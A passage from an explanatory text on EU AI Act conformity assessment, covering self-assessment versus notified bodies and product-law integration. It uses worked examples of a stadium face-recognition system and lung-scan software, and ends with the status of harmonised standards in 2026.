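Much of this work follows the steps of an impact assessment, from identifying whom the tool may harm to judging the remaining risk. The Act requires the company to consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. But the company need not consult applicants, and it has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

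The company also cannot see where people will use the tool. The city council receives 50 applications for a post and interviews ten people, which is close to the test conditions. The bank receives 2,000 applications for 20 trainee posts, and its recruiters read only the top 100.

In the second test, the top 5% of the ranking consisted of 202 men and 98 women, or 5.6% of the men and 4.1% of the women. The impact ratio was 0.73 instead of 0.81. The bank would therefore get a more unequal result even though neither it nor the provider had changed the model.

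A careful provider would test several cut-offs and use its instructions, which deployers must follow, to warn customers against the strictest ones. But it could not know that the bank's recruiters are too busy to look past the first page, that most of the bank's applicants come from two universities, or that nobody answers when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. The council must consider how it will use the tool in its fundamental rights impact assessment, but the bank, as a private employer, does not need to carry one out.

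## The two conformity procedures: self-assessment and examination by a notified body

The company with the applicant-ranking tool now has test results, a list of risks and its own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the company can sell the tool, this work must be checked against the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 assigns that check to the company itself, under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). Some biometric systems must instead go through Annex VII, in which a notified body examines both the system and its provider's quality management.

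### Which procedure applies

Providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which range from critical infrastructure to the courts, must use internal control. A bank that wants a second opinion on the ranking tool can require a private audit in its contract, but no notified body can certify the tool under the Act. The list of designation codes that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 covers only biometric systems and AI in regulated products.

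Area 1 covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. It excludes systems that only verify identity, such as a passport gate that checks whether travellers match their photographs. A provider of an Area 1 system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

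Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with the changes, gives the four situations in which a biometric system needs a notified body:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them
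- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case only the restricted part needs outside examination

Under this rule, a detailed standard can partly replace an outsider's judgement. Only the quality management standard is available so far, so a biometric provider that needed an assessment today would have to go to a notified body.

| System | Who examines it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 | The provider |
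| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body of the provider's choice |
| Other biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Depends on the law for that product |

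For police and migration systems, the data protection authority or another body with similar guarantees of independence acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor does so. This keeps sensitive systems away from commercial testers. However, the same authority must later supervise a system it approved, and its officials may be slow to find fault with their own decision.

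The special rule applies only to biometrics. A tool that helps an asylum office judge whether an applicant's evidence is reliable belongs to area 7, so its provider assesses it without a notified body.

In an emergency, police may use a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for example to find a kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage. They must ask the market surveillance authority for permission while using the system or without undue delay afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

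### Internal control

Annex VI requires three checks. The provider must verify that its quality management system meets Article 17. The provider must also examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verify that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

A compliance officer at the company that makes the ranking tool might first look for evidence that staff follow the written rules on testing. If the rules require a bias test before every monthly release but nobody can find the March results, the company can't show that it is following its own quality system.

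The officer could check the documentation using the questions that *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) sets out for each requirement, such as whether the training data were of high quality and whether the system can record events automatically. She can confirm that the company set its ten-point limit on the gap between men and women before the bias test, and can ask whether 60 disabled applicants were enough to support any conclusion about that group. She has no outside figure to compare with either the limit or the sample size.

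The third check can reveal that the file describes a different product from the one on sale. For example, the download page might still offer the old version, which penalised gaps in employment, or the monitoring plan might depend on data that customers' contracts do not oblige them to send.

Under Annex VI, the examiner need not be independent of the development team, and the provider need not send its findings to anyone. A conscientious officer can carry out the assessment well, but a cursory assessment will produce the same declaration.

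### How a notified body examines a provider

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1 in the EU's 2008 catalogue of procedures. Module H1 adds an examination of the product's design to the quality-system audit in Module H. The European Commission's *Annex VII* reproduces the steps.

The provider submits two applications to the notified body. One is for its quality management system, and in it the provider lists every AI system that the quality system covers, includes the technical documentation for each and explains how it will keep its procedures effective. The other asks the body to assess the particular AI system the provider wants to sell. In both, the provider declares in writing that it has not sent the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and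 keep the most favourable answer. It could still apply to a second body after a refusal, but notified bodies must inform each other of refusals.

The notified body decides whether the provider's quality management procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change those procedures or add an AI system to the list of systems they cover, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

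The notified body examines the technical documentation. It also gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it, remotely if appropriate.

The notified body may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Without this duty, an assessor under commercial pressure might accept whatever the provider supplied to avoid the cost of repeating tests.

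A notified body may access the trained model and its parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) only as a last resort. It must show in a reasoned request that it needs this access to judge conformity, and it must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Intellectual property and trade secret law still applies. Often the assessor will not need the parameters, because it can measure the system's error rate by running it on new data. But such tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and an assessor who has no sign of a fault will find it hard to justify requesting access.

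If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate stating its conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the system fails because of its training data, the refusal must explain what is wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. In the meantime, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the provider periodically, though Annex VII sets no interval, and may visit the premises and retest the system. If a system no longer complies and the provider does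 not correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

### A face-recognition system from application to certificate

Suppose a company has built a system that identifies banned football fans as they enter a stadium, in a country whose law allows this. The system compares camera images of each spectator with a list of 500 people and alerts the stewards when someone matches. It belongs to area 1 because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. No standards exist that the company could follow in full, so the company applies to a notified body designated for both remote biometric identification (code AIB 0201) and systems that process images and video (AIH 0204).

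The notified body audits the quality system and finds that the company's rules allow the sales director to release a new version even if the test team objects. The company changes the rule, and the notified body approves the system.

In the technical documentation, the company reports that it tested the system on 50,000 volunteers who were not on the list and that the system raised 50 false alerts, a rate of 0.1%. But the assessor finds from the test data that the company took every photograph in daylight, although most matches take place in the evening. Only 5,000 of the volunteers had darker skin, and they accounted for 20 of the false alerts. Their rate was 0.4%, six times the 0.07% for everyone else.

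The volunteers had agreed to let an assessor see their data. Without that agreement, the company might have faced conflicting legal requirements. If it had processed data on ethnic origin under Article 4a, which covers the use of sensitive data in bias tests, it could not have given other parties access. But Annex VII gives the notified body full access to test data where its task requires it, and neither provision refers to the other.

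The notified body asks for a new test under floodlights. The company has its volunteers walk past the camera one at a time and look straight at it. Real crowds do not behave like that, so the notified body runs its own test at a stadium gate with 20,000 people who have agreed to take part, half of whom have darker skin. The results are poor because only 3% of the faces in the training data had darker skin and none of the photographs came from an evening match. The notified body refuses the certificate. It does not ask for the model's parameters, because it has already found the fault through its test and the training data.

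The company collects better data, retrains the system and applies again. The table shows how the two versions performed in the notified body's test and the estimated number of false alerts each would produce at a match with 18,000 lighter-skinned and 2,000 darker-skinned spectators.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| People in each test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First version: false alerts | 12 (0.12%) | 70 (0.70%) |
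| Retrained version: false alerts | 10 (0.10%) | 15 (0.15%) |
| First version: false alerts per match | 22 | 14 |
| Retrained version: false alerts per match | 18 | 3 |

The remaining difference between 10 and 15 false alerts could be due to chance, but with such small numbers, the true rate for darker-skinned people could also be about three times the rate for others. The Act sets no maximum, so the notified body has to decide whether this is good enough, and another body might decide differently.

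The notified body must also examine the alerts that stewards will see. If ten banned fans try to enter a game and the system spots nine of them, it will produce 30 alerts, 21 of them wrong. The Act requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, so the notified body checks that the system's screens make this possible. It then issues a four-year certificate on condition that stadiums use the tested type of camera and a list of no more than 500 names.

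A year later, the football league wants to combine its clubs' lists into one list of 5,000 names. The system would compare each spectator with ten times as many faces, so false alerts could rise from 21 to roughly 210 a match. The company must tell the notified body before making the change, and a new assessment seems more likely than a supplement.

### The declaration, the CE mark and registration

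After either procedure, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, the standards the provider used and, if a notified body took part, its name and certificate. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. According to the European Commission's *Article 47*, the provider must keep the declaration for ten years, update it and show it to authorities on request.

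The provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, even when it has a certificate. If the stadium system does not meet the requirements, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the notified body missed the fault.

The provider then adds the CE mark. Software sold online carries a digital version, which must be easy to reach from the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark and must also appear in any advertising that mentions the mark. Only buyers who know what the number means can learn anything from it. A stadium manager who does can see that an outsider examined the face-recognition system, and a bank can tell from the missing number that the ranking tool did not need an outside examination.

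The provider's last step before sale is to register the system in the EU database, or at national level if the system is for critical infrastructure. Under internal control, an authority may first learn that the system exists from this entry.

### Changes after the sale

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The duty applies even if only current customers will use the new version. If the ranking tool starts to score recorded interviews as well as CVs, the company needs a new assessment, because the tool now depends on different data and may have different biases. A clearer font on the results page does not require a new assessment.

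Systems that keep learning would need constant reassessment under this rule, so the Act makes an exception for changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation. The company could write there that it will retrain the ranking tool every month on the same kinds of data, repeat the bias test and release the new version only if the gap is no more than ten points. A version that meets this limit can then be released without a new assessment.

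The exception rewards careful planning, but it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. If the company's file allowed "any update that improves performance", the company could change almost everything and claim that it had planned to. An authority could reject such a vague description only if it read the file.

Who decides whether a modification is substantial depends on the original conformity assessment procedure. A provider with a certificate must report the change to the notified body and accept its decision. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, which should at least make an obviously wrong decision harder to defend.

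### Monitoring, incidents and fines

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, under a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

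Useful data are easier to collect for some systems than for others. Stadiums can report how many alerts were wrong because stewards check each one. Employers that use the ranking tool learn how well their recruits perform but nothing about the people they rejected, so the provider may never find out that the tool ranked good candidates too low. The provider's duty to collect data does not cover a police force's sensitive operational data.

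Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the provider has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The final deadline is counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
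| Breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Other breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Discrimination can count as a serious incident, since equality law protects a fundamental right. Providers are much more likely to hear about a fault in a stadium system than in a hiring system, because a fan whom stewards wrongly turn away knows what happened, while a rejected job applicant usually does not.

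A provider that breaches its duties, for example by skipping the conformity assessment, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies. It is the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, for slightly larger ones. A multinational with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. Notified bodies face fines on the same scale if they breach certain duties, including those on independence. Giving false or misleading information to an authority or a notified body can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

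### Designs already on the market

Some systems will not go through either procedure, because Article 111(2) exempts designs already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. If the company sold its face-recognition system to one stadium in November 2027, it could sell the same version to a hundred private stadiums in 2031. That version raised false alerts for darker-skinned spectators at nearly six times the rate for others.

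The exemption also discourages improvement. Retraining the model on better data could count as a significant design change and end the exemption, and the provider would then have to meet all of the Act's requirements, including certification by a notified body. A provider that suspects a bias in an exempt product therefore has a financial reason not to fix it, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

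Companies designed the exempt products before the rules applied, and customers may depend on them. These are reasons for a transition period, but they do not explain why systems for private customers should have no final date when those for public authorities have one. AI components of the EU's large border and security databases also have a deadline, the end of 2030, if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

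### Is self-assessment enough?

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the Act never requires an outsider to examine a system before its first use, even if the system marks final exams, scores borrowers or helps decide asylum claims. The stadium example is invented, but the mistake in it is common. The company trusted its 0.1% figure because it had tested the conditions it had thought of, and its own compliance officer might well have accepted the result.

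The Act is also inconsistent about when it requires outside assessment. A biometric provider with no standard to follow must go to a notified body, presumably because broad requirements leave it too much room to judge in its own favour. Providers of credit-scoring software still assess themselves without a standard, even though they have just as much room to do so.

Legislators drew the line there because notified bodies with AI expertise are scarce, and requiring them to examine every Annex III system could delay useful products for years. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas later without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

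A shortage of assessors justifies examining some systems before others, but it does not justify the Act's choice of which to examine first. If assessors have time for only a few systems, an asylum tool should have at least as high a priority as a shop's emotion-recognition software, because wrongly refusing asylum can send someone back to danger.

Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised outside examination for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. A notified body that gains a reputation for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. Its duty to share refusals and the risk of a fine reduce the incentive to be lenient but do not remove it, so a certificate is better evidence than a company's own declaration but is not fully independent.

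Another argument for self-assessment is that the provider is legally liable for its declaration. This should influence a large company with a reputation to protect. For a small one, the effect depends largely on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 million saves €300,000 by skipping proper tests. If authorities found out, it would pay the maximum fine of €600,000 and lose €2 million when they took the product off the market. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is €130,000, less than half of what it saved. The chance would have to exceed about 11.5% before skipping the tests cost more than doing them.

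Liability therefore depends on later inspection. Under the Act, a market surveillance authority can demand full access to a provider's documentation and data sets. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to judge conformity and has found other tests insufficient. An inspector can discover much of what a notified body would have found, and can concentrate on suspicious products instead of examining every one.

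But an inspection after the sale comes too late for people the system has already harmed. An employer can invite a wrongly rejected applicant to the next round, but a person deported after a mistaken asylum decision may be impossible to find. Inspections also need a trigger, such as a complaint, and complaints about exam marking and credit scoring may be as rare as they were under New York's hiring law.

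Police and migration systems provide the least information for later checks. Providers don't have to monitor sensitive police data, and the database entries are not public, so journalists and lawyers can't use them to find a system worth questioning. Self-assessment is easiest to defend where mistakes are visible and reversible, but mistakes in these systems are often neither.

Authorities could improve oversight without more notified bodies by inspecting a random sample of internally assessed systems each year, including some used in policing and migration. Serious faults in 30 of 100 files would give the Commission a strong reason to use Article 43(6), while faults in only two would let it keep internal control with more confidence. The Act does not require such sampling, and complaints alone will not show how many self-assessments were wrong.

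## AI built into products that already need approval

The procedures in Annexes VI and VII cover stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool and the stadium cameras. For AI in a lift, a toy or a medical device, the manufacturer follows the approval procedure in that product's law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the same assessment. Section A of Annex I lists the eleven product laws that work this way. If the AI is a safety component, the product's manufacturer takes on the provider's duties, even if it bought the software from another company.

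### Why the Act borrows procedures from product laws

Suppose a lift uses AI to decide when to apply its emergency brake. EU lift law already requires an outside body to examine the brake. If the AI Act added its own procedure, a second assessor might test the same brake and reach a different conclusion. Jacobs and colleagues trace the wish to avoid such duplication to Commission papers that preceded the first draft of the Act. The Act could borrow the product laws' procedures because most of those laws, like the Act, follow the New Legislative Framework.

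Using the existing approval procedures also means that the assessor understands the product. An expert in machine learning may not know how quickly a falling lift has to stop. But legislators chose most of these procedures with mechanical, electrical or chemical dangers in mind, before they expected the products to contain AI.

The procedures differ considerably in what an outsider examines. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) explains that every procedure must cover both design and production. Some modules cover both, but Module B covers only design, so the manufacturer must combine it with Module C, D, E or F.

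| Module | What an outside body examines |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing; the manufacturer checks its own design and production |
| B | The product's design |
| C, after B | Nothing more; the manufacturer checks that its products match the approved design |
| D, after B | The quality system for production and final inspection |
| E, after B | The quality system for final inspection only |
| F, after B | Finished products, to see whether they match the approved design |
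| G | An individual product, such as one built to order |
| H | The quality system for design, production and final inspection |
| H1 | The same quality system, and the product's design |

EU law treats all these procedures as giving the same level of conformity. That is reasonable for gas boilers, since each one should be safe if it matches a safe approved design. The reasoning is weaker for AI that keeps learning, because a product that matched the approved design when it left the factory may behave differently a year later.

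### What the German mapping found

Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but write in their own names. To find out which assessment procedures apply to AI, they built a table of the product categories in the AI Act and the Section A laws. For each category, they marked every procedure, or combination of procedures, that a manufacturer may choose.

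The procedures vary widely between products, and each of the EU's standard modules is available for at least some of them. A lift installer can choose among eight routes, while a toy maker uses Module A if it follows harmonised standards and Modules B and C if it does not. Medical devices have their own procedures. Module H1, the closest match to the AI Act's Annex VII, is available only for lifts and cableways. The procedure depends on the product and often on the manufacturer's preference, but not on what kind of AI the product contains. Jacobs and colleagues found that this creates three gaps.

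AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product itself needs an outside assessment. This rule does not account for AI making a product more dangerous, though it seems sensible for harmless products, where AI rarely needs much scrutiny. For example, a manufacturer may use Module A (self-assessment) for a fan designed for workshops where explosive vapour is rare. Suppose it replaces the fan's simple heat cut-out with a model that predicts overheating. The model may fail in conditions missing from its training data, but it is not high-risk because the fan still needs no outside approval.

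Some product laws partly fill this gap. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, and the medical device rules have similar provisions, but most other product laws do not.

**Custom-made medical devices.** The Medical Devices Regulation exempts devices made for a particular patient from outside assessment, except for implants in the highest risk class. AI in the exempt devices therefore doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, however dangerous a mistake would be. A neurologist could prescribe software built to predict one patient's seizures and adjust her medication, and none of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably overlooked this case and call for an urgent correction. Few companies write software for a single patient, so the gap is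 probably small now, but it could grow as treatment becomes more personalized.

Modules B and C together cover only the product, while Module H covers only the organisation behind it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI needs both kinds of assessment. A single inspection cannot show how a learning or opaque system will behave later, so the assessor also needs to know how the company monitors the system and responds to unexpected behaviour. The product itself still has to be examined, because good procedures do not prove that the system works.

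### Three versions of Article 43(3)

Article 43(3) of the AI Act determines how much of the Act's conformity assessment an assessor must add to a product's existing approval procedure. Legislators have changed this requirement since 2024.

The original wording, which still appears on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires the assessor to examine the AI system's documentation and data, and to test the system if the provider's own tests are inadequate. It does not require an audit of the quality management system. A manufacturer using Modules B and C could therefore have gained approval without an outside check on who was allowed to release a retrained model.

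The Commission's November 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the EU, added the quality audit but deleted the sentence about documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this only reversed the gap, because under Module H an assessor could approve a company's procedures without examining its AI system. The proposal also referred to Annex VII in general, so a court might have read it as requiring the whole annex, including the examination of the system. But a manufacturer could reasonably have argued that the examination was not required.

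In the final text, the European Parliament and Council removed the doubt by keeping the quality audit and listing the parts of Annex VII that apply: point 3 on the audit, points 4.3 to 4.5 on examining and testing the system, the paragraph on retraining in point 4.6, and point 5 on surveillance after approval.

| | 2024 text | 2025 proposal | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality management system | Only if the product law requires it | Compulsory | Compulsory |
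| Examination of the AI system's documentation and data | Compulsory | Not clearly compulsory | Compulsory |
| Further tests if the provider's are inadequate | Compulsory | Not clearly compulsory | Compulsory |
| Surveillance after approval | Only if the product law requires it | Unclear | Compulsory |

This is a substantial change for manufacturers that use Modules B and C, which now face an audit that their product law never required, although the recitals call it a "technical correction". Jacobs and colleagues completed their article in March 2026, so their criticism applies only to the two earlier versions.

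### The gaps that remain

The final text largely closes the third gap but not the other two, because Article 43(3) applies only to AI that already counts as high-risk. The amendment changes Article 6 but does not extend it to products that need no outside approval, so the fan and the seizure software remain outside the Act's requirements.

Manufacturers also keep the option of avoiding an outside assessor by following standards. Suppose a toy robot uses AI to stop its arm when it touches a child. If that AI is high-risk, the manufacturer can do its own check of the toy only if it follows both the toy standards and harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI. No standards or specifications cover all those requirements yet, so the manufacturer could not use this option. Once they do, a manufacturer that follows them and the toy standards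 will not need an outsider to examine the robot or the company.

The amendment also helps settle whether the AI in such a toy counts as high-risk. The final text supports the view that it does, since it describes products with high-risk AI whose manufacturers may still choose the standards route. Jacobs and colleagues also take this view. They reject a strict reading of Article 6(1), under which a toy that can avoid outside approval does not "require" it and so its AI is not high-risk, because that reading would make the rule about following both sets of standards pointless.

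Changes after approval are another weak point. Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, the notified body assesses changes to a certified system, but Article 43(3) does not extend that point to these products. A substantial modification still requires a new assessment. Smaller changes are governed by the product law, which may contain few rules for a model that the company updates every month.

If a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, the product procedure now takes priority, which can make the assessment stricter. For example, if only Annex III applied, the provider of software that ranks emergency patients by urgency would assess it without a notified body. But the software will need a notified body if its class under medical device law requires one.

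### Machinery and duplicated requirements

The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also covers cars and aircraft. For Section B products, the EU incorporates the AI Act's requirements into the law for each type of product rather than applying them directly. For machinery, the Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI in machinery are available, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

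A company that makes robot arms will therefore follow one main law instead of two. But if the Commission is late, as it was with its guidelines on classification, only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules will cover the AI that stops the arm when a worker comes too close.

The change could also reopen the third gap. The Commission can add requirements to the Machinery Regulation but can't change its assessment procedures. According to the mapping, manufacturers can choose Modules B and C even for machines that always need outside approval. The robot company will need a quality system, but under those modules it appears no assessor will have to audit that system.

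Products that stay in Section A may face fewer duplicated requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission cannot lower the overall level of protection, and the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. It also cannot limit Article 43, so the conformity assessment will remain, but the assessor may have fewer requirements to check.

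Much will depend on what the Commission considers equivalent. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks to patients, so repeating that work under the AI Act would add little. The AI Act also covers discrimination, and a careful exemption would leave those requirements in place.

### One assessment of software that reads scans

Software that marks possible lung cancers on chest scans belongs to class IIb, the second-highest of the four classes in medical device law, because a missed cancer can seriously harm a patient. It needs outside approval, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of official guidance, says the AI Act does not change a device's class. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical documentation and assessment, provided the combined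 versions fully cover both sets of requirements.

The company chooses a device procedure that combines a quality audit with an examination of the documentation. One notified body checks both laws.

| Part of the assessment | Medical device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | Design, suppliers and complaints | Data management and testing of retrained models |
| Risks | Harm to patients | Harm to fundamental rights, including discrimination |
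| Performance | Clinical evidence that the software works | Suitable training data, and accuracy for specific groups |
| Use | Instructions for safe use | Automatic logs, and controls that let radiologists overrule the software |

During the audit, the notified body finds that the company records crashes and complaints but rarely learns about cancers the software missed, which another hospital may discover months later. The company arranges for five hospitals to send follow-up results for patients whose scans the software cleared.

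The documentation reports that the software found 368 of 400 cancers in a test, or 92%. The assessor finds that only 5% of the training scans came from an older type of scanner, which many small hospitals still use. On test scans from those machines, the software found only 80% of cancers. The notified body refuses approval, and the company collects more scans, retrains the software and tests it on new patients.

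| | Newer scanners | Older scanners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in each test | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| First version: cancers found | 304 (95%) | 64 (80%) | 368 (92%) |
| Retrained version: cancers found | 302 (94%) | 73 (91%) | 375 (94%) |

The remaining difference between scanners could easily be due to chance. The assessor also checks that the retrained version did not find more cancers simply by flagging more healthy people. Among 1,600 healthy patients in each test, false alarms rose only from 160 to 164. The notified body approves the software, and the company signs one declaration of conformity covering both laws.

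Under the 2024 text, the company could have chosen a device procedure with no quality audit, and the problem with missed cancers might have gone unnoticed. A good assessor might have found the scanner problem under device law alone, because the company has to show that the software works for its intended use. But for class IIb, device law lets the notified body examine the documentation for only a representative sample of a company's devices. If the company sold several similar products, the notified body might have sampled a different one. The AI Act requires the AI system's documentation to be examined, but the 2026 amendment does not mention sampling, so it is unclear which rule prevails.

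### Should medical devices follow machinery?

The medical technology industry wanted the same treatment as machinery. The industry association MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate procedure for AI in cancer-detection software would duplicate device checks "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, Medical Device Network reported. The Council wanted to keep both laws applying in parallel, and its position prevailed.

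The industry's objection is a weak criticism of the procedure, since Article 43(3) provides for one assessment, but a stronger criticism of the requirements. The scan company has to show that the same risk file satisfies two laws with different wording, which takes work even where the laws require the same thing. The Commission could solve much of that problem by using its power to limit duplicated duties, without moving medical devices out of Section A.

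The dispute continues in a revision of the medical device laws that the Commission proposed in December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the revision would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. An expert from the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a publication for regulatory specialists, that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into the device laws. Such a system could protect patients just as well, but only if the revised laws keep both the quality audit and the examination of each AI system.

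## Standards, assessors and costs

The AI Act depends on harmonised standards and on notified bodies whose staff understand machine learning, and both have been slow to arrive. For example, a toy maker can't check its own AI robot without harmonised standards that cover the AI, and a company that sells scan-reading software needs a notified body with machine learning expertise.

### How a standard gains legal effect

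The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. In 2025 it replaced that request with one that matched the final Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

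CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts draft each standard in a working group and try to reach consensus. The Commission reads the draft before a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. A draft passes only if enough of these bodies support it and together represent a large enough share of the population. The experts then deal with the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text.

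CEN and CENELEC can now publish the standard, and companies can follow it, but it has no special legal effect yet. The European Commission must first check that the standard fulfils the request and gives the protection the law requires, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and cannot decide what satisfies EU law, so the legal effect has to come from a public authority. The Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

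A cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only those articles. If the company with the applicant-ranking tool follows the standard on quality management, an authority that doubts its procedures must show what is wrong with them. The company still has to prove by other means that the tool is accurate and that its training data are suitable.

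The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether following the quality management standard gives a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The 2026 amendment, in a passage on joint standards for AI and product law, refers to a presumption that also covers the section containing Article 17. Authorities will probably accept that the presumption extends to Article 17, since the Commission has cited the standard.

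### One cited standard and a queue of drafts

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to reach the Official Journal, 41 months after the original request.

The draft standard's progress shows why the work is slow. The public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too few people, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The committee set aside five days in March to debate the disputed comments. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the national bodies approved a revised text in a vote that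 closed on 11 June.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Parliament gives October as the publication date, but that is the month of the citation. A company that adopted the standard in August had evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity until the citation.

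The other standards were still in development in October. The table gives the status of each main draft in February 2026, as described by ETUC.

| Draft | Subject | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission before public enquiry; revised scope awaiting approval |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission before public enquiry |
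| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In public enquiry |

EN 18286 was cited eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry closed at the end of March 2027 would be cited in mid-December, about two weeks after the duties for Annex III systems begin. A draft that passes its first vote could move faster. But the bias and dataset standards deal with questions at least as contentious as quality management, so providers would be unwise to count on them being cited in time.

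The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe. The regulation is unlikely to become law in time to help with the standards already being drafted.

### Should private bodies write these standards?

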